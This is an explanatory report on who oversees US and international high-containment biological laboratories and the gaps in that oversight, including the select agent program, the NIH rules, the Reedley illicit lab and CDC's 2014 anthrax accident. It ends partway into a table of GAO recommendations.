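# Who monitors high-risk research laboratories, and can their compliance with safety rules be verified?

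## What is a high-risk laboratory, and what does oversight of one consist of?

Laboratories in many countries grow, store and experiment on organisms that can kill people, livestock or crops. They do so to diagnose disease, develop vaccines and treatments, and learn how pathogens spread. An organism may escape by accident, or someone may take it and use it to cause harm. Governments, funders and the institutions themselves set rules to prevent both. Who checks whether a laboratory follows these rules depends on the country, the organism, the owner of the building and the source of the money.

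### The four biosafety levels

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual published jointly by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets out the usual way of grading such laboratories. It defines four biosafety levels (BSL), and many other countries use a similar scale. The table follows *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

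| Level | Organisms | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Lab coat, gloves, eye protection; work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk organisms that may cause disease through accidental inhalation, swallowing or skin contact | As at BSL-1, with any step that could splash or throw up fine droplets done in a safety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure) |
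| BSL-3 | Organisms that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | All work in a safety cabinet; sometimes respirators |
| BSL-4 | Organisms with a high risk of airborne transmission that may cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or treatment exists | Airtight laboratory with filtered exhaust air; sometimes full-body protective suits |

A high-containment laboratory is one at BSL-3 or BSL-4, where the building itself provides much of the protection. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard features of a BSL-3 suite: separation from other laboratories, a double-door entry, air filters, and lower pressure inside than outside, so that air leaks in rather than out.

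In one example of BSL-3 work, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison isolated H5N1 bird flu viruses from Texas dairy cattle for *Phylogenetic analysis of H5N1 influenza viruses isolated from dairy cattle in Texas*. Ebola virus belongs at BSL-4. In *Bundibugyo Ebola Diagnostics and Global Outbreak Preparedness*, a scientist from one BSL-4 laboratory says it does more than store dangerous viruses, and that its work includes diagnostics, vaccine evaluation, tests of treatments and animal models.

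The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. Scientists also sort pathogens into four risk groups, but Garbuglia and colleagues point out that a group-3 pathogen does not always require a BSL-3 room, because the laboratory has to assess the particular procedure first. That assessment involves judgement, so a laboratory and whoever checks it may disagree. Some institutions also describe their laboratories as "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra protections. According to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023), no international guidance and very little national guidance defines the term, and little or no research shows that the additions make riskier work safe enough. Where the term has no definition, an inspector cannot check whether a laboratory meets it.

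Biosafety protects against accidental exposure or release, while biosecurity protects against theft, deliberate release and misuse. The contents of a single freezer may need both. In 2003, a biosafety failure led to the escape of the SARS virus from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus, and that training and record-keeping were poor. The standard American example of a biosecurity failure dates from the 1990s, when a man unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The two aims can conflict, because a public list of what each laboratory holds would help neighbours and the local hospital prepare for an accident but would also help thieves.

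### How many there are

Nobody keeps a comprehensive international register of high-risk laboratories, so every total comes from someone's search. The largest total comes from *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3) and BSL-4 Laboratories for Public Health Threats Reduction*, which Muluneh, Moa, Lim and MacIntyre published in the *Journal of Public Health* in 2025. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the study found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States, and 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries.

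Other counts of BSL-4 laboratories are much lower. The World Health Organization has reported 43, and King's College London counted 69 in 2023. The counts differ partly because they use different definitions. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) includes laboratories under construction or planned in its total, whereas Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds*, drawing on the journal *Science*, puts the number in existence at 51. But definitions don't explain all of the difference. GAO reported in February 2026 that 19 countries and Taiwan had BSL-4 laboratories, which is 14 fewer places than the mapping study found.

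The United States has also had trouble counting its few BSL-4 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues compare counts for around 2008 of 12 by the Federation of American Scientists, 11 by another group, and five by GAO, and they find the gap worrying. But the first count included three laboratories under construction and two of unconfirmed status, and the second included four under construction. Without those, each count falls to seven, which is still two more than GAO's figure and an odd error for such a small and dangerous category.

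The method of counting matters even more for BSL-3 laboratories. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, searched a database of biomedical papers for authors who reported working at BSL-3. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* says that the search favoured precision over completeness, so a laboratory on the list almost certainly exists, but many others will be missing. For example, the search would miss a hospital laboratory that tests patients' samples for tuberculosis and publishes nothing. It found BSL-3 laboratories in 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, compared with 149 in the later study. It also counted institutions rather than individual laboratories, and one institution can run several.

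So 3,515 is the number that one determined search found, and the true figure could well be higher. It implies about 1,650 BSL-3 laboratories in the United States, an estimate that comes from academics rather than a government list. In *High-Containment Laboratories*, her testimony to Congress as a GAO director, Denigan-Macauley (2017) recalled GAO's 2009 finding that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. When she testified, the government had still not made any single body responsible for determining how many it needed.

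Outsiders may know little about a laboratory beyond its location. Focal Points' *Study Finds 3,625 High-Containment Biolabs Worldwide* reports that the mapping study found detailed public information on location and pathogens for 955 BSL-3 laboratories, about 27%. This figure deserves some caution because Focal Points is an advocacy newsletter that campaigns for a moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties). The article's headline also says the other 73% decline to disclose this information, but the count shows only that the researchers did not find it.

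### Where the rules come from

The same safety rule can apply to a laboratory because the law demands it, a grant requires it, official guidance recommends it, or the institution chose to adopt it. For example, a rule that a laboratory must have and follow a written biosafety plan suited to the organism could come from any of these sources.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) describes the US rules for laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as potentially severe threats to people, animals or plants. These laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, the regulator that CDC runs with the Agriculture Department's inspection service, and must have a written plan. A laboratory without a plan has broken the law and faces legal penalties. It may also have trouble renewing its registration, because its certificate lasts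 three years at most and inspectors visit before they renew it.

A laboratory's duty to follow safety rules can also come from the terms of a grant. The main American example is the NIH Guidelines, which cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (genetic material that scientists have spliced or made artificially). GAO explains that an institution that takes any NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind, including projects that others fund. An institution that violates the guidelines breaks an agreement with its funder and risks losing the funding. A company that has never taken NIH money for this work has no such funding to lose.

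If the plan appears only in official guidance, a laboratory faces no penalty for not having one. The biosafety manual that sets out the four levels is the leading American text on the subject, but it is advisory, so a laboratory that ignores it may be reckless without breaking any rule.

In the last case, only the institution's own policy requires the plan. The institution can respond to a lapse by disciplining the scientist or closing the room, but it can also overlook the lapse or rewrite the policy. Unless some other rule requires it to report the lapse, it doesn't have to tell anyone outside.

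In practice, the four overlap. Institutions often copy the manual into their own policies, and select agent inspectors use it to guide parts of their inspections, so a sentence that is only advice in one laboratory can be treated as a requirement in another. Asking whether a laboratory "complies" is therefore incomplete without specifying what it must comply with and what happens if it does not.

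### Who does the checking

The body that sets a rule is not always the one that checks compliance with it. The Wisconsin bird flu study, which lists its approvals, is an example. The Federal Select Agent Program had approved the laboratory for work with these viruses. Part of the money came from a federal institute, so the study was also subject to a federal policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results somebody could readily use to cause harm. But a university subcommittee reviewed the grant under that policy and decided that the work fell outside it. A university official then reviewed the manuscript and reached the same conclusion.

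Self-checking of this kind is the most common form of oversight. Many institutions have a biosafety committee that reviews their own hazardous work, and even the select agent regulations require each registered laboratory to name one of its own people as the official responsible for compliance. Insiders are well placed to check because they are there every day and know the organism, the equipment and which colleagues take shortcuts. But they share an employer with the people they check, and a finding against a major project costs that employer money and damages its reputation. Denigan-Macauley told Congress that GAO had found in both 2009 and 2014 that federal oversight of these laboratories was "dependent on self-policing".

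A funder or customer is further removed from the laboratory and has leverage because it can stop paying, but it tends to focus on what it is buying. In November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had repeatedly sent one of the department's training centres the wrong material since 2011. The material was a toxic form of ricin, a potentially lethal poison. GAO reports no resulting deaths or severe illness. Funders also want results, so they share some of the laboratory's reasons to avoid delay.

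Independent checking is done by a body that is organisationally separate from the laboratory and does not depend on it. Government regulators are the most obvious example, though a regulator is not independent of a laboratory that its own agency owns. Private certifiers, which examine laboratories against a published standard such as ISO 35001, the international standard for managing biological risk, are harder to classify. A certifier is a separate organisation, but if the laboratory chooses and pays it, it has a financial interest in keeping the laboratory as a client. Accreditation, in which another body vouches for the certifier's competence and impartiality, is meant to reduce that concern. The question has somewhat limited practical importance for now, since Garbuglia and colleagues find that few laboratories use ISO 35001 and that many countries will license a laboratory without any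 such certificate.

### GAO's five elements of effective oversight

An overseer needs more than independence from the laboratory to be effective. GAO identified five elements of effective oversight: independence, ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and enforcement authority. It drew them from earlier reviews of nuclear safety and of oil and gas, where accidents are rare but can have far-reaching effects. In 2017 it applied them to laboratory oversight and judged that the Federal Select Agent Program had shortcomings in all five.

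GAO discussed the elements with officials, outside experts and non-governmental organisations to make sure they suited pathogens. Its assessment was qualitative, with no scores. The elements are a well-considered specification for an overseer, but GAO did not test whether laboratories with such an overseer have fewer accidents.

GAO's definition of independence requires an overseer to be structurally distinct and separate from those it oversees. Denigan-Macauley cites nuclear power as a precedent. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress, after growing criticism of this conflict of interest, created the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Britain's Health and Safety Executive meets GAO's definition because none of the laboratories it oversees belong to it.

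The ability to perform reviews depends on inspectors having access to laboratories and their records, and knowing the requirements well enough to recognise a breach. Under this heading, GAO also considers whether inspectors focus on the laboratories where the risk is greatest, since an agency with full access might still waste much of its inspectors' time if it treated every laboratory the same. Regulators in Britain and Canada concentrate on laboratories that have a documented history of problems or do riskier work.

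Technical expertise means having enough staff, with enough skill, to make sound assessments of safety and security. Some regulators abroad make up for a shortage of expertise by relying on a laboratory's own scientists for knowledge of the pathogen. This is sensible up to a point, but it gives up some of the independence that the first element is meant to secure.

GAO defines transparency more narrowly than usual. The overseer should give key information, "as applicable", to those most affected by a laboratory's operations, which would naturally include the people who work there and live nearby. The definition falls well short of requiring the overseer to publish everything, and in 2017 GAO found no consensus on what more the American regulator could release without creating a security risk.

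Enforcement authority is clear and sufficient power to require compliance. A body that can only advise does not have it, even if its staff are expert and its access is unrestricted. GAO looked at whether the regulator used its powers consistently. If a laboratory cannot tell what penalty a breach will bring, it has less reason to avoid the breach and perhaps less reason to report it.

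## Which US laboratories must answer to an outside inspector, and which to nobody?

The United States has no general licence for high-risk laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching biosafety law that carries enforceable penalties. Outside inspection therefore depends mostly on whether a laboratory holds a select agent and whether its institution takes federal research money. If neither applies, the laboratory may still need an import permit or a city's permission, and workplace safety law still protects its staff, but a biosafety inspector may never visit.

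This arrangement developed piecemeal. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, several federal agencies paid for new high-containment laboratories, each according to its own needs and budget. GAO surveyed 12 agencies for its 2009 review and found that none was responsible for tracking all these laboratories or regulating biosafety across them. As a result, nobody was assessing the combined risk, or whether the country had more such laboratories than it needed or could run safely. GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor name one body to evaluate the laboratories as a whole, though that body would not have inspected them.

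### Registering with the Federal Select Agent Program

The strictest oversight applies to select agents, which an institution may not hold for research without registering. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 sets out the steps:

1. The institution files an application with CDC if the organisms threaten people, or with the Agriculture Department if they threaten animals or plants. For organisms that threaten both people and animals, it can choose. The form lists the premises, the organisms and toxins, the planned work, where it will happen and everyone who will have access.
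2. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars those people from access. It also checks the institution itself, unless that is a government body. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 people as barred, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. A clearance lasts three years.
3. Inspectors visit to verify the application and confirm that the laboratory meets the regulations.
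4. Once the institution has met every requirement, the program issues a certificate that covers only the organisms and work described in it. The institution must apply again to add a room or an organism, or to change the aims of a project. The program approved 960 amendments of all kinds in 2024.
5. The institution renews its registration, typically at least every three years.

This can take years. Of the 15 new applications before the program in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, two of them from 2019. The program approved seven, including one of the two from 2019.

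At the end of 2024, 230 entities were registered and 8,902 people were cleared to work with select agents. Each entity is an institution that may run many laboratories and may be approved to work at more than one biosafety level.

| Type of entity | Share of the 230 | Approved for BSL-3 work | Approved for BSL-4 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 36% | 69 | 2 |
| State or local government | 29% | 65 | 0 |
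| Commercial | 17% | 16 | 0 |
| Federal government | 13% | 20 | 5 |
| Private non-profit | 5% | 11 | 1 |
| All | 100% | 181 | 8 |

No company has approval to work with select agents at BSL-4, but an American company could still have a BSL-4 laboratory, because laboratories have to register only if they hold a select agent. GAO pointed this out in its 2009 review, after CDC officials said they must already know of every BSL-4 laboratory in operation because one costs too much to build unless the owner intends to use select agents. GAO's example was a BSL-4 laboratory that Virginia was building in Richmond. If the state tested the building with harmless stand-ins and did its diagnostic work with chemical reagents, gene probes and inactivated organisms, the law would not require it to register.

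The officials did not claim to know this for BSL-3 laboratories. Owners often build laboratories to the BSL-3 standard for future work and use them for lower-risk work in the meantime, and many organisms that require BSL-3 are not select agents. In a 2007 GAO web survey, some institutions with high-containment laboratories said they held no select agents and had not registered. GAO did not choose the respondents at random, so their answers show that such laboratories exist but not how common they are.

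Subtracting the 181 registered entities from the roughly 1,650 American laboratories implied by the mapping study does not give the number of unregistered BSL-3 laboratories, because one entity can have several laboratories. In 2008, the 242 entities with BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC had 1,362 such laboratories between them, and each entity decided for itself whether a "laboratory" meant one room or a suite.

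Diagnostic laboratories face lighter requirements. A hospital that finds plague bacteria in a patient's sample must notify the program and report what happened to the material, but it does not have to register beforehand. Registered and unregistered laboratories sent the program a total of 1,484 such notifications in 2024.

### The NIH Guidelines

The other main federal rules are the NIH Guidelines for work with spliced or synthetic genetic material, which institutions must follow as a condition of their research grants. They require the institution to set up a biosafety committee, which reviews proposed experiments and periodically reviews ongoing work.

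NIH keeps some control, and its comparison of current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026) lists what it requires today. An institution must register its committee and update the details every year. It must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses to NIH within 30 days, and possible exposures at BSL-3 or BSL-4 immediately. It also needs NIH's approval before it lowers a project's containment level. But the committee does most of the checking, and NIH relies mostly on what the institution reports.

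The guidelines cover modified organisms but not natural ones, so a university can grow a dangerous natural pathogen outside both regimes, provided that the pathogen is not a select agent and nobody alters its genes. GAO found in 2009 that many companies not bound by the guidelines followed them voluntarily as the accepted standard for this kind of work, though these companies are free to stop.

### What the August 2026 draft would change

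NIH proposes to replace the guidelines altogether. Its draft policy, published on 19 August 2026 in *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biomedical laboratory research involving "biohazards". The term covers natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms (except plants), toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), if they pose a known or potential risk to human health. The policy would therefore end the distinction between modified and natural pathogens at any institution with NIH funding. Like the current guidelines, it would also apply to projects at those institutions that are funded by others.

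A senior official would also have to give a written assurance that the institution will comply, and make its biosafety policies and procedures available. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. The assurance would be a little like a select agent certificate, except that the select agent regulator sends inspectors to the laboratory before granting one, while NIH would rely on the institution's promise and paperwork.

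In other respects the draft would relax control. The full committee now has to review the research, but under the draft one member or a small group could approve some lower-risk work on its behalf, such as research with natural pathogens in risk group 2 (moderate risk) or with well-understood cell lines. Reports of minor incidents at the two lower biosafety levels, such as an animal bite that needs only first aid, would go to the institution's own offices, and the institution would have to post them online. Committees could lower the containment level for risk group 2 organisms themselves, while NIH would still decide first-time requests for the more dangerous groups. Modified plants would fall outside the policy. Overall, the draft would put more kinds of research under institutional committees and have NIH review fewer routine decisions, which is sensible only if the committees are good.

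NIH took comments on the proposed policy until 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it could not take effect before April 2027. It would not bind institutions that take no NIH money. NIH asked only for suggestions on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

### One private laboratory, rule by rule

Suppose a start-up grows drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to test new antibiotics. Investors pay for everything, and the company bought its unmodified strain from an American supplier. Tuberculosis spreads through the air and can kill. The federal biosafety manual recommends BSL-3 precautions for growing the bacteria, but they are not on the select agent list.

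| Rule | Does it apply? | Would anyone visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | No, because tuberculosis is not on the list | No |
| NIH Guidelines | No, because the company takes no NIH money and has not modified the organism | No |
| Draft NIH policy of 2026 | No, because the company takes no NIH money | No |
| Workplace safety law | Yes | Possibly, most likely after a complaint, serious injury or death |
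| Federal import permit | Only if the company brings the organism in from abroad | Possibly, before CDC grants the permit |
| State or city rules | Depends on the address | In some places |

Workplace safety law requires the company to protect its staff from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously harm them, and tuberculosis cultures clearly qualify. But the law does not protect the people next door, and its inspectors have to cover every kind of workplace. An import permit offers a better opportunity to check biosafety, because CDC can inspect the premises before issuing it. The company avoided that check by buying its strain from an American supplier. Local rules vary the most. Boston requires a permit for a BSL-3 research laboratory, while in many other cities the company would need only the usual business and building permits.

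A conscientious company would still write a biosafety plan and follow the manual, and its landlord or insurer might require it to. But the company could run for years without a visit from anyone whose job is to check biosafety. Before it could keep plague bacteria, it would have to submit an application and undergo FBI checks and a site inspection.

The difference between those two situations doesn't closely match the danger to the neighbours. Botulinum toxin is in the top tier of select agents, but a poisoned person cannot infect anyone else, whereas tuberculosis spreads from person to person. The Federal Select Agent Program reserves the top tier for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. That is a reasonable way to decide which organisms to keep from terrorists, but it leaves out some that could escape by accident and spread.

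Nobody seems to have estimated how much work falls into this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The share without outside oversight must be smaller, since some companies hold select agents and others take NIH grants.

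### Reedley and Las Vegas

A laboratory in Reedley, a small farming town in California, made this gap a political issue. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer there, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026), she went in and found about 1,000 laboratory mice, vials with labels such as "HIV" and "Malaria", and workers filling pregnancy test kits. One refrigerator was labeled "Ebola".

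Inspectors had already seen something similar at the business's previous address in Fresno. According to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*, a local television report on the later trial, a customer sued the company, Universal Meditech, over its COVID tests, and the court ordered an inspection. The inspectors found refrigerators holding pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Prosecutors said the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, then tried to escape the lawsuit by moving to Reedley, about half an hour away, and changing the company's name. So a civil court had sent inspectors to the business before any biosafety regulator did.

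Several public bodies became involved after Harper's discovery, each dealing with part of the problem. The city could enforce its building and safety codes, and the county health department applied to a civil court for a warrant to clear the site. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could investigate the test kits. CDC examined the warehouse's contents and, according to the county's court application, identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including dengue, hepatitis B and C, rubella and "SARS coronavirus". But the Los Angeles Times reports that nobody ever tested the vials. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the case faulted CDC for declining to test them. CDC disputed the committee's account and said it had no authority to seize samples on its own initiative.

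The lack of testing matters because the select agent regulator's powers depend on what was in the vials. Dengue, hepatitis and rubella viruses are not select agents. The original SARS virus is one, the virus that causes COVID-19 is not, and "SARS coronavirus" could mean either. Ebola virus is in the top tier of select agents. The operator committed one of the most serious breaches possible under the select agent rules if the refrigerator held what its label said, but broke none of them if it held only old test kits. The label alone is not enough to establish what was inside, and if the remaining samples are gone, nobody can now find out.

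In 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts of conspiracy, wire fraud, distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and making a false statement to the FDA. KTNV reports that he had fraudulently sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million. None of the counts was for keeping pathogens, although ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) describe him as convicted of operating the laboratory. ABC30 reported in August that the court had delayed sentencing to allow a motion for a new trial, and KMJ reported a further delay in October. State health officials were due to remove the last materials from the warehouse on 9 November 2026, almost four years after Harper entered it, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley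 Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

Other claims about Reedley remain allegations. The House committee reported that Zhu had received more than $1.3 million in unexplained payments from banks in China. The payments are suspicious, but they don't show what the pathogens were for. Some officials fear that the business hid something worse than fraud. Zhu's lawyer denies that he ran an illicit biological laboratory or worked for the Chinese government, and says he sought asylum in the United States because of that government.

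The Las Vegas discovery followed a tip from someone who worked at the house, KTNV reports. On 31 January 2026 police and federal agents searched the five-bedroom home and removed laboratory equipment and more than 1,000 samples of unknown liquid from its garage. Zhu had offered the house as security for bail and had called it about 400 times in the previous year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Property records connect the home's owner to one of Zhu's aliases. The local sheriff said the materials were consistent with those in Reedley.

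The samples went to an FBI laboratory, but nearly a month after the search it was still unclear what they contained or what anyone had planned to do with them. Police arrested the alleged property manager, Ori Solomon, on federal weapons charges and accused him of disposing of hazardous waste improperly. Zhu's lawyer says his client was not involved in any laboratory there. There is good evidence that somebody stored biological-looking samples in a suburban garage, but little evidence so far that anyone did research on them.

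Both discoveries appear to involve the same man, so they cannot show how common hidden laboratories are. Outsiders got inside because of a customer's lawsuit, a garden hose and a worker's tip, and biosafety regulators arrived only afterwards. The House committee warned of the threat from "unlicensed and unknown biolabs", but "unlicensed" is slightly misleading, because federal biosafety licences exist only for laboratories that hold select agents.

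### The executive order and the bills

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. Most of it concerned federally funded work, particularly "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. But according to Mondaq, a legal news site, section 5 requires the White House science office to develop and carry out, within 180 days, a strategy to govern and track dangerous gain-of-function research and other high-risk work done without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service noted that previous policies had not covered such research.

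The 180 days ended at the start of November 2025. The order also gave the science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the existing policy on federally funded work. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might turn out to be dangerous in this way needs a risk assessment, an internal review and a recommendation from a new federal review body before it can be funded.

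Federal funding agencies are to set up this body, which the policy calls "independent" and "third-party", so it will be independent of the scientists but perhaps not of the agencies that want the research done. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered, which provides an outside check on the declarations but not on the laboratories.

The rules for privately funded research are much less strict. A university that receives federal life sciences money must identify any privately funded research of this kind on its premises and report it to its main funder every year. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, with a warning that failure to do so may affect its chances of federal money later. This is because, according to the policy's first footnote, stopping such research at all American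 institutions would require a new law. The policy was published more than a year after the order called for a strategy on private research, but it offered only an interagency working group to explore a new law and other options.

The timetable is also unsettled. The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, which would end in mid-January 2027, and keeps federally funded work suspended until the guidance and the review bodies exist. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the effective date, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, gives agencies 120 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant applicants, describes implementation as still under way.

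None of this would have applied to Reedley, where nobody has shown that any gain-of-function research took place, or to the tuberculosis start-up, which only grows a natural strain. The bills that the Congressional Research Service listed in March 2025 wouldn't cover them either. S. 854, the Risky Research Review Act, would set up a new federal board to vet high-risk biological projects before the government funds them. S. 738 and H.R. 1864 also concern federally funded gain-of-function work. All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

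The proposal closest to a single national system is a federal policy on biological risk, which the Congressional Research Service presented to Congress as an option. The policy would align oversight across agencies and give institutions one consistent review process. Depending on how Congress wrote it, it could still leave out laboratories with no federal connection. Requiring every laboratory to register would go further and would most directly address GAO's 2009 finding.

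### The case against wider licensing

A licence probably would not prevent another Reedley, because the people who most need watching, such as someone who moves a business to escape a lawsuit and gives investigators a false name, are unlikely to apply. Honest start-ups would fill in the form, pay the fee and wait for inspection, so most of the burden would fall on laboratories that were already trying to be safe. This is a weaker reason to have no licence at all, because a licensing law would let an official who found a place like Reedley close it for being unlicensed, without first having to prove what was in the vials.

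Capacity is probably the more serious practical problem. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 for its 230 registered entities, and some applications had still been waiting for years. Another 230 institutions would double its caseload. Unless Congress paid for many more trained inspectors, the existing ones would have less time for laboratories that hold anthrax and Ebola, and the country might be less safe. A hospital or vaccine company that needs a BSL-3 room during an outbreak also cannot wait five years for permission.

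Deciding what to license is also hard. GAO points out that the biosafety level depends on the work, so it can change from one day to the next. The manual recommends BSL-2 for diagnostic work on anthrax and BSL-3 for experiments that spray it into the air. A law that licensed BSL-3 rooms would tempt owners to describe their work as BSL-2, and a law based on a list of organisms would miss any that were not listed. The July 2026 policy is meant to avoid both problems by describing dangerous outcomes instead. But *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund.

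Some infectious disease and biosafety specialists object to the whole direction of policy, telling Infection Control Today that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. They were talking about a funding ban, which stops research outright. A licence would not have to stop any research, but a slow or expensive one could have some of the same effect, particularly on small companies. The select agent figures are only limited evidence of whether rules drive laboratories out. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities gave up their registrations, but the three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the organisms.

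Most of these objections apply to a full licence with inspections and are much weaker against a simple duty to notify. Diagnostic laboratories already have a similar duty when they find a select agent in a sample. Requiring every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory to give a federal agency its address, a list of its organisms and the name of a responsible person would cost little and would finally produce a count of these laboratories. The agency could then send its inspectors to the few that looked most dangerous. It would still have to protect the list from thieves, and an operator like the one in Reedley would not be on it.

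## Who inspects the government's own laboratories?

Most of the entities approved for select agent work at BSL-4 belong to the federal government. They are subject to the same select agent regulations as universities and companies, and the same program inspects them. But the two agencies that run the program, CDC and the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS), also own high-containment laboratories registered with it, so inspectors sometimes have to inspect their own employer's laboratories.

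### How CDC and APHIS inspect each other

The agencies' main remedy is to trade the lead role in inspections. Under a memorandum they signed in 2012, APHIS provides the lead inspector whenever the program inspects a laboratory that CDC owns. In March 2015 they added that CDC would lead inspections of laboratories owned by the Agriculture Department. However, GAO reported in 2017 that CDC inspectors still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens, and that APHIS inspectors could do the same at their own department's laboratories.

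Both agencies have also reorganised to separate their inspectors from their scientists. In 2003, after GAO and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) raised concerns, CDC moved its half of the program to an office that had no registered laboratories. The APHIS half used to report to a director whose division included laboratories that the program inspected. Since 2013, APHIS has put its half under different managers and given the program's director direct access to the head of the agency. One complex of APHIS laboratories remained in the same division as the APHIS inspectors, so CDC oversees it.

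Under these changes, an inspector's immediate boss does not run the laboratory under inspection, but the head of each agency is still responsible for both the inspectors and the laboratories.

### The 2014 anthrax accident at CDC

In June 2014, about two years after the 2012 agreement, CDC had an embarrassing accident. Scientists in its bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta were testing a faster way to identify bacteria. They treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, then put some of the material on a culture plate to see whether anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so they sent treated material to lower-containment laboratories, where colleagues who thought it was harmless handled it without the precautions that live anthrax requires. A week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate still in the incubator.

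CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of staff. None of them became ill, and CDC later concluded that they probably had not been exposed to live bacteria. But the scientists had relied on a test too short to show whether their method worked.

CDC investigated itself and published a critical account that July, blaming mainly the lack of a written, approved plan for the experiment. APHIS inspected separately and reported further problems, including anthrax in unlocked refrigerators and expired disinfectant. A House subcommittee held a hearing, and CDC closed the laboratory. On 11 July, four weeks after the scientist noticed the growth, CDC announced that it had stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

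Safety lapses at other government laboratories were also discovered that summer. In July, CDC's leaders learned that one of their influenza laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The recipients had identified the problem in May, about six weeks before CDC's leaders heard about it. GAO reports that NIH also found decades-old vials of smallpox in July, in the storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on NIH's campus.

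The anthrax accident gives mixed evidence about having the two agencies inspect each other's laboratories. APHIS was willing to criticize CDC publicly. But it had been responsible for leading inspections of CDC laboratories since 2012, so if the refrigerators had been unlocked for long, earlier inspections had not fixed the problem. A scientist discovered the accident while looking at an old plate. A fully independent inspector might easily have missed it too, because the error was in a single experiment that lasted a few days.

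### GAO's 2017 review and its 11 recommendations

GAO examined the whole program three years later, partly with the help of 18 outside experts in fields such as biosafety, nuclear safety and aviation. Many of them doubted that the program could be entirely independent when it inspected CDC and APHIS laboratories. One said that agencies cannot be independent if they regulate themselves. CDC officials, however, told GAO that CDC's own agency-wide risk assessment had not identified the program's structural independence as a key concern.

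GAO found that the agencies had not followed their own agreement. After the March 2015 amendment, APHIS led at least three inspections that CDC should have led. In May 2015 it inspected a laboratory that its scientists ran with the Agricultural Research Service, the Agriculture Department's research agency. It inspected a laboratory belonging to the research service that November and one of its own in December. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the amendment, which may well be true, and GAO did not report that the inspections were lenient. But the program had no process for ensuring that the right agency led, so its main protection against a conflict of interest depended on officials remembering the amendment.

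GAO made 11 recommendations on six subjects, addressing most of them once to each agency. GAO now lists all 11 as closed and implemented.

| Subject | Number | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
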